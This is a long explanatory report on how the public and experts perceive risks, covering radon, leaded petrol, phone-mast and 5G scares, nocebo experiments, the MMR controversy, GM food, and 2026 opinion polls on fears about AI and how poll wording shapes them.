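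Slovic and colleagues argue that average yearly deaths leave out much that people reasonably care about. Suppose mountain climbing and a chemical plant each kill 20 people a year. The climbers chose the danger and enjoy the sport, while the plant's neighbours may have had no say and get none of the profit. Someone can know that the death tolls are equal and still reasonably want the government to deal with the plant first. It is also reasonable to worry more about catastrophes than about scattered deaths, since an accident that kills a thousand people in one town may also destroy the town.

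This defence of the public has limits. The researchers had asked about the risk of dying across American society as a whole, so participants who rated an item as riskier because it was unfair were answering a different question. Some of the disagreement was also about facts. The government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any year, although an official review later concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 people within months, and UN agencies later projected up to 4,000 cancer deaths among those most exposed, though other estimates are higher. Deaths in an average year greatly understate the harm from an accident of that kind, but a forecast of 100,000 deaths is a factual claim that concern about fairness can't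 justify.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed all nine studies that had compared expert and lay judgements of risk, and found little evidence that experts judged differently or more accurately. Most of the studies had not checked accuracy. None had matched the two groups on traits such as age, sex and education, which are linked to how risky people think things are. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, found the same problem in a later study of the Y2K bug, in which 93 percent of the experts were men, compared with 63 percent of the public.

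The objection is good, but I don't expect differences in sex or schooling to explain the whole gap between 0.92 and 0.62.

A more likely weakness is that there were only 15 experts, and they worked with death statistics professionally. A lawyer who has read those statistics will reproduce them well but won't necessarily be a better judge of dangers they leave out.

Two later studies gave experts a fairer test. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, compared insurance underwriters' and university students' judgements of life-threatening events. The underwriters did only modestly better, and both groups had similar biases. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots with 28 trainees of the same sex and educational background. The pilots' ratings of 13 kinds of incident, such as bird strikes and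 power loss, followed the true frequencies more closely. Frequency is an imperfect measure of danger, though, because a rare rotor failure can be deadlier than a common electrical fault.

Experts seem to judge well when they get prompt, regular feedback. American weather forecasters make predictions constantly and soon find out whether it rained, and for some kinds of weather they have beaten the statistical models. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, add that practice isn't enough without attention. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but estimated the frequency of certain hands no better than lay people did. Engineers rarely get such feedback on disasters. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to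 have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges did.

### Dangers that the public missed

Critics of regulation have looked hard for false alarms, including the 88 alleged cases that Hansen and colleagues checked. Real dangers that the public misses get less attention, because people don't protest about a danger they haven't noticed. Radon in homes and lead in petrol are two of the clearest examples.

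Radon is an invisible radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and collects in buildings. Swedish researchers measured it in ordinary houses in the 1950s, and by the 1960s studies of uranium miners had linked it to lung cancer. This evidence made a warning about household radon credible, although levels in homes were usually far lower than in mines and nobody had measured their effect. Direct evidence came in 2005, when the Oxford epidemiologist Sarah Darby and her colleagues pooled 13 European studies and found that lung cancer rose with the amount of radon in people's homes.

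Most Americans first heard of radon in homes after December 1984, when an engineer named Stanley Watras kept setting off the radiation alarms at a Pennsylvania nuclear power station because of radiation from his house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published advice for households in 1986. In 1988, about 30 years after the Swedish measurements, it joined the Surgeon General in urging people to test their homes. The agency now estimates that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, mostly among smokers.

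In 1987 the EPA compared its experts' ranking of environmental problems with opinion polls. The experts placed indoor radon among the worst cancer risks, but the public worried much more about hazardous waste sites. Householders were slow to respond to radon even after warnings about it.

Peter Sandman, an American specialist in risk communication, proposed an explanation that year. He split risk into "hazard", the expected harm, and "outrage", everything else that upsets people about a danger, such as having no choice, being treated unfairly or distrusting whoever is responsible. Experts focus on hazard and the public mostly on outrage, so they rank dangers differently. Radon is a large hazard but causes hardly any outrage, because it is natural, it kills people one at a time after many years, and there is no company to blame. In the early 1980s, New Jersey officials found that some houses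 stood on soil containing industrial radium waste, which gives off the same gas. Residents there demanded action, and the government eventually removed the soil.

Sandman and his colleagues later tested the idea with invented news stories about a chemical spill. Readers judged the spill riskier when the story was full of outrage, while the seriousness of the spill made very little difference. But outrage did not change what readers said they would do, so it may matter more for opinions than for behaviour.

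Lead in petrol fits the theory less well. In 1921 a General Motors engineer found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Public health scientists warned the government about the compound in 1922, before the fuel went on sale. In October 1924 it killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and left others hallucinating. Newspapers called it "loony gas", and several cities banned the fuel.

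The alarm over leaded petrol did not last. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no obvious poisoning among the drivers and garage workers it examined, and saw no good grounds for a ban. It also called for more research, and the lead industry paid for most of it. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use nearly everywhere before anyone noticed. The EPA issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 74 years after the first warnings. Americans' average blood lead fell 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990.

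An industry had exposed whole populations, including children, to lead, a poison, without asking them, but people can't be angry about an exposure they don't know about. The harm was mostly a small loss of intelligence spread over millions of children, and no parent could see it. For decades the best-known authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose research the industry funded, and he maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless.

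Like the critics' list of false alarms, these two cases cannot show how often the error happens.

### Which signals people read well

People are good at recognizing danger when deaths are sudden and visible. They reacted to the five deaths in 1924 within days. They can usually tell which of two dangers kills more people when the difference is large. They also notice when a technology could cause a disaster, a risk that an average of past deaths can hide.

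People are much worse at judging harm that is slow or scattered. Slovic and colleagues list diabetes, stroke, tuberculosis, asthma and emphysema among the most underestimated causes of death, and tornadoes, floods and fires among the most overestimated. Lightning is as dramatic as a tornado, but people underestimated it, perhaps because it usually kills one person at a time.

Small risks that people take repeatedly are also hard to judge. Slovic and colleagues calculated that a fatal car accident happened about once in 3.5 million trips, so skipping the seat belt on any one trip seems harmless. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of dying rises to 1 percent and the chance of a disabling injury to 33 percent. In a small pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered a single trip.

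Good luck misleads people in the same way. Most drivers think they are better than average, and a careless driver who gets home safely every day has little reason to doubt it. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after a quake and then fade.

Smoking shows that people can learn to recognise a slow danger. Cigarettes kill people one at a time, decades after they start smoking, and few people dread them. Yet all three lay groups in *Rating the Risks* ranked smoking third or fourth out of 30 hazards, close to the experts' ranking of second. By the time of that study, Americans had heard official warnings for more than ten years, backed by death statistics that don't exist for a new technology.

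## How does an unfounded technology scare take hold, and why do some persist?

A groundless scare can spread in weeks, whereas Americans took decades to learn the danger of smoking, despite official warnings and supporting death statistics. Researchers explain the rapid spread of scares partly by how news of a danger changes as people pass it on, and partly by how readily people adopt a belief that others already seem to hold.

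### How a small event becomes a big one

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public concern and expense. They drew on communications theory, in which a relay can strengthen or weaken a signal as it passes it on, and suggested that people and institutions do the same with news of a danger.

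The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania shows how a scare can take hold. A reactor overheated and released some radioactive gas, which probably killed nobody. But people took the accident as a signal of worse to come, because it suggested that the operators did not understand or control the reactor. A train crash can kill dozens without changing how people see trains, because people already know how trains go wrong.

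Next, the signal passed through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations: scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups, local opinion leaders and friends. Each notices only some of the information, interprets it, judges what ought to happen and passes on the result. Alarm tends to grow when information is plentiful, when experts contradict one another, when the story is dramatic and when it evokes a powerful image, such as a mushroom cloud. During the accident, people heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days.

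People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have effects far from the original event. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter rules for the industry and hardened opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although those are the riskiest stages of running a reactor. Something similar happened with cheese. When Switzerland ordered the destruction of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but people around the world then cut their consumption of the cheese by more than a quarter, whoever had made it.

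The same stations can also weaken a warning, as they did with radon. The framework therefore describes alarms well afterwards but predicts them poorly. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and did not claim to have a full theory. They also rejected the idea that there is a true risk for society to distort. That is hard to accept, because without an independent measure of the danger, nobody could tell an exaggerated risk from one that people had finally noticed.

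In a laboratory experiment, Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a topic and had each person pass a message to the next along a chain. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially on topics that people dread. Showing people the balanced information again did not correct this.

### How repetition makes a claim seem true

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein described how a claim can gain believers mainly because people keep hearing it. Repetition makes the claim come to mind more easily, so it seems more plausible and more people repeat it.

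People join a scare partly because they treat other people's beliefs as evidence. Suppose four neighbours wonder whether a new phone mast causes headaches. The first two have had headaches lately and blame the mast. The third has felt fine, but she reasons that two people's experience outweighs her own, so she agrees with them. The fourth has also felt fine, but he gives way because the other three disagree with him. A visitor would now count four believers, without knowing that only two ever had evidence for the belief and that the other two had evidence against it.

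People also join in to protect their reputations. A councillor who doubts the mast is dangerous may keep quiet for fear that voters will think he does not care about their children. Kuran and Sunstein called people who deliberately set off these cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They thought such campaigners could also do good by drawing attention to a danger that officials had neglected. To limit the harm from other campaigns, they proposed shielding civil servants from sudden public demands and giving everyone easy access to a scientific database on risks.

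### From power lines to phone masts

People have feared the invisible fields around one technology after another for more than 40 years. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in the Denver area who had died of cancer were more likely than other children to have lived near power lines carrying heavy currents. They estimated the fields from the wiring outside each house rather than measuring them. Later studies mostly found no danger at ordinary levels. But when researchers pooled those studies, leukaemia was about twice as common among children with the strongest fields at home, who made up fewer than one in a hundred. Bias in which families took part may explain that result. The scare is mostly unfounded, but a small possible risk remains unresolved.

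Phones use radio waves, which are a different hazard from the fields around power lines. A power line's field cycles 50 or 60 times a second, while a phone's cycles hundreds of millions of times or more. Neither has enough energy to break the bonds in DNA, which X-rays can do. But to a worried parent, both are invisible and hard to avoid.

In January 1993 David Reynard, a Florida man who was suing a phone manufacturer, told viewers of *Larry King Live* that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. Shares in phone companies fell within days. A court later threw out his case for lack of evidence.

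In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic", and many people took this as confirmation that they cause cancer. As Germany's radiation protection office, BfS, explains, the label refers to the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer at all. It doesn't measure a phone user's own chance of getting cancer. The WHO agency plans to reassess radio waves by 2029.

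Evidence from human studies has since become much more reassuring. Hansen and Tickner had classed mobile phones as undecided because too few people had used them for more than ten years. In 2024 researchers working for the World Health Organization reviewed 63 studies and found no link with brain cancer even among long-term users, according to The News International's *No link between mobile phones and brain cancer*. BERENIS, the Swiss government's expert group, is more guarded about radio waves in general. Its *Assessment of WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of RF-EMF* (2025) found the evidence too thin and mixed for firm conclusions, but it also found hardly any sign of substantial harm to healthy people.

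The main remaining dispute is over studies of rats. A 2025 review that relied heavily on an American study reported with high confidence that radio waves cause brain and heart tumours in laboratory animals. Korean and Japanese teams then repeated much of the American study, each using 210 rats and a dose 50 times the limit for the public. Neither team found an increase in tumours, according to *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), from the Australian radiation agency ARPANSA.

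A strange version of the fear appeared early in 2020, when mobile companies were installing 5G, a new generation of network, as COVID-19 spread. Some people claimed that 5G caused the illness or weakened the body against it, and others said that lockdown was a cover for putting up masts. Viruses cannot travel on radio waves, and the disease was spreading in countries that had no 5G. *'Corona? 5G? or both?'* (Bruns et al., 2020) traces the claim's spread on Facebook from small conspiracy groups to celebrities and religious leaders with large followings. From 30 March, a long post that was especially popular in southern Africa urged readers to burn the equipment. By 30 April, the news site ZDNet had counted 61 suspected arson attacks in the United Kingdom alone.

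Older campaigns gave the claim that 5G spread COVID-19 a ready audience, and the claim helped those campaigns in turn. Many established opponents of 5G doubted the claim, according to *COVID-19, 5G conspiracies and infrastructural futures*, but protests against the technology increased during the pandemic. Both the people who believed the claim and the opponents who doubted it added to the alarm about 5G.

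Very few people seem to have firmly believed the claim linking 5G to COVID-19. In a British survey in May 2020, more than 20 percent agreed at least a little that 5G causes the coronavirus, but the survey offered four ways to agree and only one to disagree. In a Norwegian survey with balanced answers, which asked whether 5G affected the spread of COVID-19, 2.4 percent agreed and 0.7 percent fully agreed. *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories* covers both surveys, along with the harassment of British phone workers and the kidnapping of technicians in Peru by people who said they were acting against 5G.

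For *Pylons ablaze*, Jolley and Paterson (2020) surveyed 601 British adults, who had signed up online to take part in research, on 10 April. They asked about belief in a link between 5G and COVID-19, then showed participants a news report about burning masts and asked whether the fires were justified. On a seven-point scale, belief averaged 1.93 and justification 1.72, and the two had a correlation of 0.53. Belief was less closely related to people's own willingness to do the same (0.31), which averaged only 1.23. Belief also correlated with conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by the secret plots of powerful groups (0.51).

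Jolley and Paterson argue that such beliefs make people angry, and that angry people, especially paranoid ones, are more willing to excuse violence. In their data, though, each extra point of belief went with 0.44 more points of justification for violence, and anger accounted for only 0.01 of that. They also questioned everyone once, so they cannot show whether the belief led people to excuse the fires or whether people who already hated the authorities accepted both.

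### Real headaches from a signal that was off

About 3 to 5 percent of people say that radio waves give them headaches, tiredness or other symptoms. Their symptoms are real, and cancer statistics won't persuade them that something else is the cause. But researchers can test whether radio waves are responsible.

In *Are some people sensitive to mobile phone signals?* (2006), Rubin and colleagues at King's College London tested 60 people who often got headaches within 20 minutes of using a mobile phone and 60 who did not. Each participant had sessions with a normal pulsing phone signal, a steady signal and a sham, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The sensitive group did get headaches, but the sham triggered them as effectively as the signal. Sixty percent of the group thought the phone signal was on when it was, and 63 percent thought so when it was off, so they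 did no better than guessing (d′ ≈ −0.08).

This is the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect, in which people who expect something to hurt them develop real symptoms. People who believe a signal is on become anxious and pay close attention to their bodies. They notice a tightness in the head that they might otherwise have ignored, or the worry itself causes one, and they blame the signal, so every headache seems like new evidence. In the King's trial, 93 percent of participants said they had used their symptoms to decide whether a signal was present.

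People without a long history of symptoms can also report them after exposure to a harmless device. Witthöft and Rubin showed 147 volunteers either a BBC documentary about the dangers of wifi, which the BBC later admitted was misleading, or a film about the security of mobile data. As Discover's *How to Convince People WiFi Is Making Them Sick* recounts, the volunteers then put on a headband with an antenna, were told it would emit a new kind of wifi, and watched a wifi symbol flash on a laptop for 15 minutes. The antenna did nothing, but 82 of them reported symptoms and two asked to stop early.

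In this experiment, the documentary increased symptoms mainly among viewers who were already anxious, though Witthöft had expected a general increase. Many people who saw the harmless film also felt ill. Journalists often overstate the result by citing it as proof that alarming television makes people ill. Witthöft also regretted not including a group who wore no headband and simply watched for symptoms, since watching for symptoms might itself produce some.

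A later experiment tested the effect of an alarming film separately from the effect of believing that one is exposed. Verrender, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *What is the effect of alarmist media and radiofrequency electromagnetic field (RF‐EMF) exposure*, showed 144 healthy Australians either an alarming film about wireless technology or a science programme. They then told each person truthfully whether a phone-like signal was on, and a meter beeped and flashed to prove it. The film made people much more worried but did not increase their symptoms, whereas knowing that the signal was on did. Total symptom scores, out of a possible 3,400, rose by an average of 138 points with the signal on and fell by 48 with it off. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had found that a film made symptoms worse, so the effect of media reports is uncertain and probably small. Studies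 have repeatedly found that believing one is exposed increases symptoms.

Nocebo effects may not explain why people first come to believe they are sensitive to radio waves. The sociologist Maël Dieudonné interviewed 40 people who believed this and found that their symptoms generally began before they suspected radio waves. In *Answer to Böhmert et al* (2020), he also questions how closely laboratory conditions resemble everyday life. A plausible explanation is that people often fall ill for some other reason, find an explanation in public discussion of wireless technology, and then begin to react to the technology because they expect to.

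### Why refutation often fails

People who learn that they can't detect a signal may still believe they are sensitive to it. Nieto-Hernandez, Rubin and colleagues (2008), in *Can evidence change belief?*, telephoned 61 of the people from the King's trial who had reported sensitivity, explained the overall findings and told each person whether their own guesses had been right. Six months later, they reached 58 of them, and those who had guessed wrongly rated themselves just as sensitive as those who had guessed correctly.

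Of the 61 people, 24 began to wonder about other causes, and some found that a relief. The other 37 kept their explanation. Most of them suspected a fault in the experiment, such as a broken transmitter or the wrong frequency, and a few distrusted scientists or thought the phone industry was behind the study. One said a homeopath had confirmed the sensitivity. The design was also awkward because about half the group had guessed correctly by luck and been told so, which three of them took as proof.

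Campaigners can reject a result in the same way. *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms* (Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues, 2007) tested mast signals, and Cohen, Carlo and colleagues (2008) wrote to the journal that the data showed a reaction. They had one reasonable point, since the original team had explained away a difference with one of the two signals. But blinded trials by other teams have mostly found no difference.

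Official attention can also revive a scare. In September 2026 the US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked the public for information about electromagnetic fields, including stories from people who believed that phones or wifi had harmed them. *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (Pappas, 2026) quotes the bioengineer Kenneth Foster, who expects many alarming anecdotes that shed little light. Because of the nocebo effect, sincere people would send in such stories whether or not the fields were harmful.

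### Vaccines: refuted, but at a cost

The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism was easier to test, because whole countries keep vaccination records. In 2002 Danish researchers compared autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, more than half a million in all, and found no difference. In Britain, though, the scare was near its height. Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who led the 1998 study of 12 children, had told a press conference that parents should choose separate vaccines. The share of English two-year-olds who had received MMR fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to about 80 percent in 2003–04.

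Journalists amplified the claim partly by giving both sides equal coverage in an effort to be fair. *Towards a Better Map* (Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, 2003) reports a survey of the British public during the controversy. More than half thought both sides must have equal evidence because they received equal coverage, and fewer than a quarter knew that most of the evidence supported the vaccine.

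Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted the study, and Britain's medical regulator struck Wakefield off for serious professional misconduct. Vaccination of two-year-olds passed 90 percent again in 2011–12, but that did not protect the children whose parents had refused it during the scare, and an outbreak around Swansea in 2012–13 struck many of them as teenagers. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence.

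### Genetically modified food: opposition without a forecast

Opposition to genetically modified (GM) food has persisted despite scientific agreement about its safety. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than other crops. An earlier Pew Research Center survey found that 88 percent of scientists in a large American association thought GM food was safe, compared with 37 percent of the public.

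Some opposition to genetically modified food does not depend on any claim about danger. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found that 64 percent of the Americans they surveyed opposed it. Of these opponents, 71 percent said it should be prohibited no matter how small the risks or great the benefits. These absolute opponents were more disgusted than other respondents at the thought of eating it, and disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after accounting for people's views of the risks and benefits.

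Survey respondents can tick "no matter what" without having to act on it, so the true share of absolute opponents may be lower. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) also disputed the role of disgust, arguing that the usual questionnaire partly measures other feelings. Still, a person who thinks it wrong to alter living things is making a moral objection rather than a mistaken prediction, and a safety study will not answer it. The same goes for objections to the power of seed companies. Only the belief that GM food makes people ill counts as an unfounded scare.

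In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked Americans how well they understood GM food and then quizzed them on science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood it. Studies in France and Germany gave similar results. People who feel well informed have little reason to look anything up, which may be one reason the opposition lasts. Fernbach and colleagues did not find the same pattern for climate change, so overconfidence is not a reliable mark of opposition to science.

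### The same features in sound warnings

Unfounded scares have a good deal in common, but each of their usual features also turns up in warnings that proved right.

| Feature | An unfounded scare | A sound warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see the danger | Phone masts and headaches | Radon in homes |
| Children are the victims | MMR and autism | Lead and intelligence |
| A dramatic story reaches the press | The tumour on *Larry King Live* | The "loony gas" deaths |
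| A dissenter defies the experts | Andrew Wakefield | Yandell Henderson on leaded petrol |
| An industry profits from the product | 5G and COVID-19 | Lead companies, which paid for the research |
| Officials insist that all is well | MMR | British beef |

In 1990, as the cattle disease BSE spread, Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, had himself photographed offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger to show that beef was safe. In 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Two years later, officials told the same public that the MMR vaccine was safe. Parents who distrusted them were applying a reasonable lesson from BSE to a vaccine that was in fact safe.

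A better guide is whether a claim holds up as the tests improve. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that industrial gases would destroy ozone. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later aircraft measurements showed ozone falling where reactive chlorine from those gases rose. By contrast, the apparent link between radio waves and headaches disappeared in tests where neither the participants nor the researchers knew whether the signal was on.

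Believers in a failing claim may also revise it to fit the evidence. *Wireless radiation and health* (2025) acknowledges that the predicted epidemic of brain cancer never came, and offers the possible explanation that the waves harm only a sensitive minority. Well-founded warnings can also change. Concern about lead shifted from poisoned workers to children, but scientists had measured the lead in children's blood and teeth and found that those who had absorbed more did worse on intelligence tests. By contrast, blinded trials have looked for people sensitive to wireless radiation for more than 20 years without finding them.

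## What do people say they fear about AI, and how firm are the answers?

Researchers could check people's fears of botulism and strokes against death records, but they can't do that for most fears about AI, because the worst harms people have in mind have not happened. Instead, they have many opinion polls from 2026. In nearly all of them, most Americans say they are uneasy about AI, but how uneasy depends a good deal on the question.

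Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Politico had released a poll by the London firm Public First. In that poll, 17 percent of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

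Other polls asked about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64 percent said "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share in February.

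| Poll | Dates (2026) | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | Pace of AI | 63% too quickly |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI | 64% too fast |
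| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Americans are among the people more worried about AI. In Pew's 25-country survey *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in Britain in September 2026.

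### Which fears come first?

None of these polls asked people to rank their fears about jobs, misuse, deception, harm to children, loss of control and extinction in a single question. A ranking that combined different polls would mostly reflect differences between their questions, so comparisons within one poll are the safest evidence.

Jobs rank first among fears about AI in most of these polls. The polling company YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens on 14–16 August 2025 whether AI's effect on each of 17 parts of life had so far been positive or negative. Job security was rated worst.

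| Part of life | Negative effect | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Job security | 58% | 12% |
| News and the media | 49% | 17% |
| The youngest generations | 45% | 26% |
| Schooling and education | 43% | 29% |
| Democracy in the US | 41% | 10% |
| International peace and security | 36% | 14% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 23% | 43% |

The question was about effects that people thought they had already seen, so the answers are weak evidence of how much they fear future disasters. The answers do show that people don't judge AI negatively in every area, since they thought it had done more good than harm in medicine.

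People expect job losses to happen mainly to others. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, 70 percent thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. But only 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 citizens from 31 March to 2 April, 64 percent expected fewer jobs in the country, but only 41 percent of workers expected fewer in their own industry.

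People can be right both that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they will keep their own. If AI removed one job in ten, nine workers in ten would still keep theirs. Some of the gap between the two beliefs may also come from the same optimism that makes most drivers think they are better than average. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, was less optimistic, and told reporters that he could picture self-driving trucks driving the motorway around the clock.

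Worry about children is nearly as common. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64 percent of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in education and 27 percent thought it would do more good than harm, compared with 54 and 32 percent a year before. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans who disagreed about AI and jobs largely shared a concern about its impact on the youngest generation.

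Pollsters rarely ask about deception directly, so the evidence is indirect. News and the media came second in YouGov's list. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 42 percent doubted that they could tell a real video from an AI-made one, and 28 percent said they had shared a video and later learned it was AI-made. The 28 percent excludes people who shared such a video and never found out.

In September, Quinnipiac asked people to choose between misuse and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about harm to humanity from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A forced choice shows which worry is bigger, but not how many people have each one. Someone very worried about both has to pick one, so a third of Americans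 can pick autonomous agents in this poll while most worry about them in the CBS poll.

The AP-NORC poll did not make respondents choose between priorities. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation. The question was about the government's duties, and someone may think keeping control is very important without expecting to lose it.

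Together, the polls suggest that fears about jobs are the most widespread, that fears of deception and harm to children are somewhat less common, and that people worry more about misuse than about AI acting alone. When the research group Clearer Thinking had people rate 16 concerns about AI, the possibility of AI systems themselves suffering came last by a clear margin. Demographic characteristics explained only 8 percent of the differences in how worried people were.

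### AI, asteroids and aliens

Extinction is hard to place in this order because it can look like one of the most widespread fears or a minor one, depending on the question. In the August 2025 YouGov poll, people chose from a list up to three causes of human extinction that they thought most likely. In a 2023 YouGov poll, people said how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes.

| Possible cause | Among the three most likely (2025) | At least somewhat concerned (2023) |
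|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 66% |
| Climate change | 34% | 52% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 53% |
| An asteroid or meteor | 22% | 37% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | Fifth of nine, between 42% and 52% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | Not asked |
| A religious apocalypse or act of God | 12% | 42% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | Not asked |
| A solar flare | 7% | Not asked |
| Zombies | 3% | Not asked |
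| An alien invasion | 2% | 25% |

AI is fifth in both columns. When people could choose only three causes, fewer than one in six chose AI, about as many as chose a volcano or tsunami. But when they were asked about each cause separately, more than four in ten were concerned about AI.

In 2023, a quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, but in a poll two years later only 2 percent put it among the three most likely causes. Americans may have changed their minds about AI in that time, but they probably didn't lose most of their fear of aliens. The drop more likely comes from how the questions were asked. The 2023 poll let people say they were concerned about every cause, and one in ten were concerned about all nine, while the later poll limited them to three.

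A list can also remind people of dangers they would not have thought of. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, avoided this by asking people to write in the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. YouGov's British surveys use a list. In 2016, 5 percent of Britons chose robots or AI among the three most likely causes, and YouGov (2023) reported a ten-point rise after ChatGPT became famous. The list may have inflated the percentages, but it can't explain the rise, because YouGov had been asking the same question for years.

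### What does "concerned" measure?

A person can be concerned about an event because it is likely or because it would be terrible. Homeowners who think they have a one in a thousand chance of a fire this year may still be concerned enough to buy insurance. If two people tell a pollster they are "very concerned" about extinction, one might put the chance at 1 percent and the other at 50 percent.

Quinnipiac's wording is even easier to agree with, because the question is whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Many AI researchers who think extinction is very unlikely would agree that it could. The 73 percent therefore includes people who expect extinction, people who think it is a remote possibility that deserves attention, and perhaps people who had never considered it before the poll.

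The Politico question looks closer to a probability, but the words don't correspond to numbers, and "almost certain" is ambiguous when applied to a risk. A respondent may mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or only that the risk almost certainly exists. Some of the 17 percent may also expect the world to end anyway. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports that a third of people in an American study felt that the world would end in their lifetimes. Respondents who expect this may be choosing an answer that reflects their view of the world more than their view of AI.

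The answers a poll offers matter as much as the wording of its question. Quinnipiac found in March that 80 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About ten days later, YouGov asked people to tick any feelings they had about advances in AI from a list, and only 47 percent ticked "concerned". Another 54 percent ticked "cautious", 31 percent "curious", and 23 percent each "scared" and "hopeful", with some people ticking more than one. Quinnipiac telephoned a random sample while YouGov surveyed an online panel, which may account for a little of the difference. Most of it probably arises because Quinnipiac offered the mild answer "somewhat concerned" and YouGov did not. A person with mostly good feelings about AI can say they are somewhat concerned about it, but may tick only "curious" on a list.

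People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which is why the British survey with four ways to agree that 5G causes the coronavirus found so many believers. In a University of Wisconsin survey, *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, but 51.7 percent agreed that it will have valuable unintended outcomes. The figures add up to 121 percent, so unless different people answered the two items, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. That is a sensible position, since most large technologies have had both kinds of outcome, but quoting only the first figure would make the public sound gloomier than it is. In the same survey, more people thought AI in science would make life better for the average person (45.4 percent) than worse (34.9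 percent).

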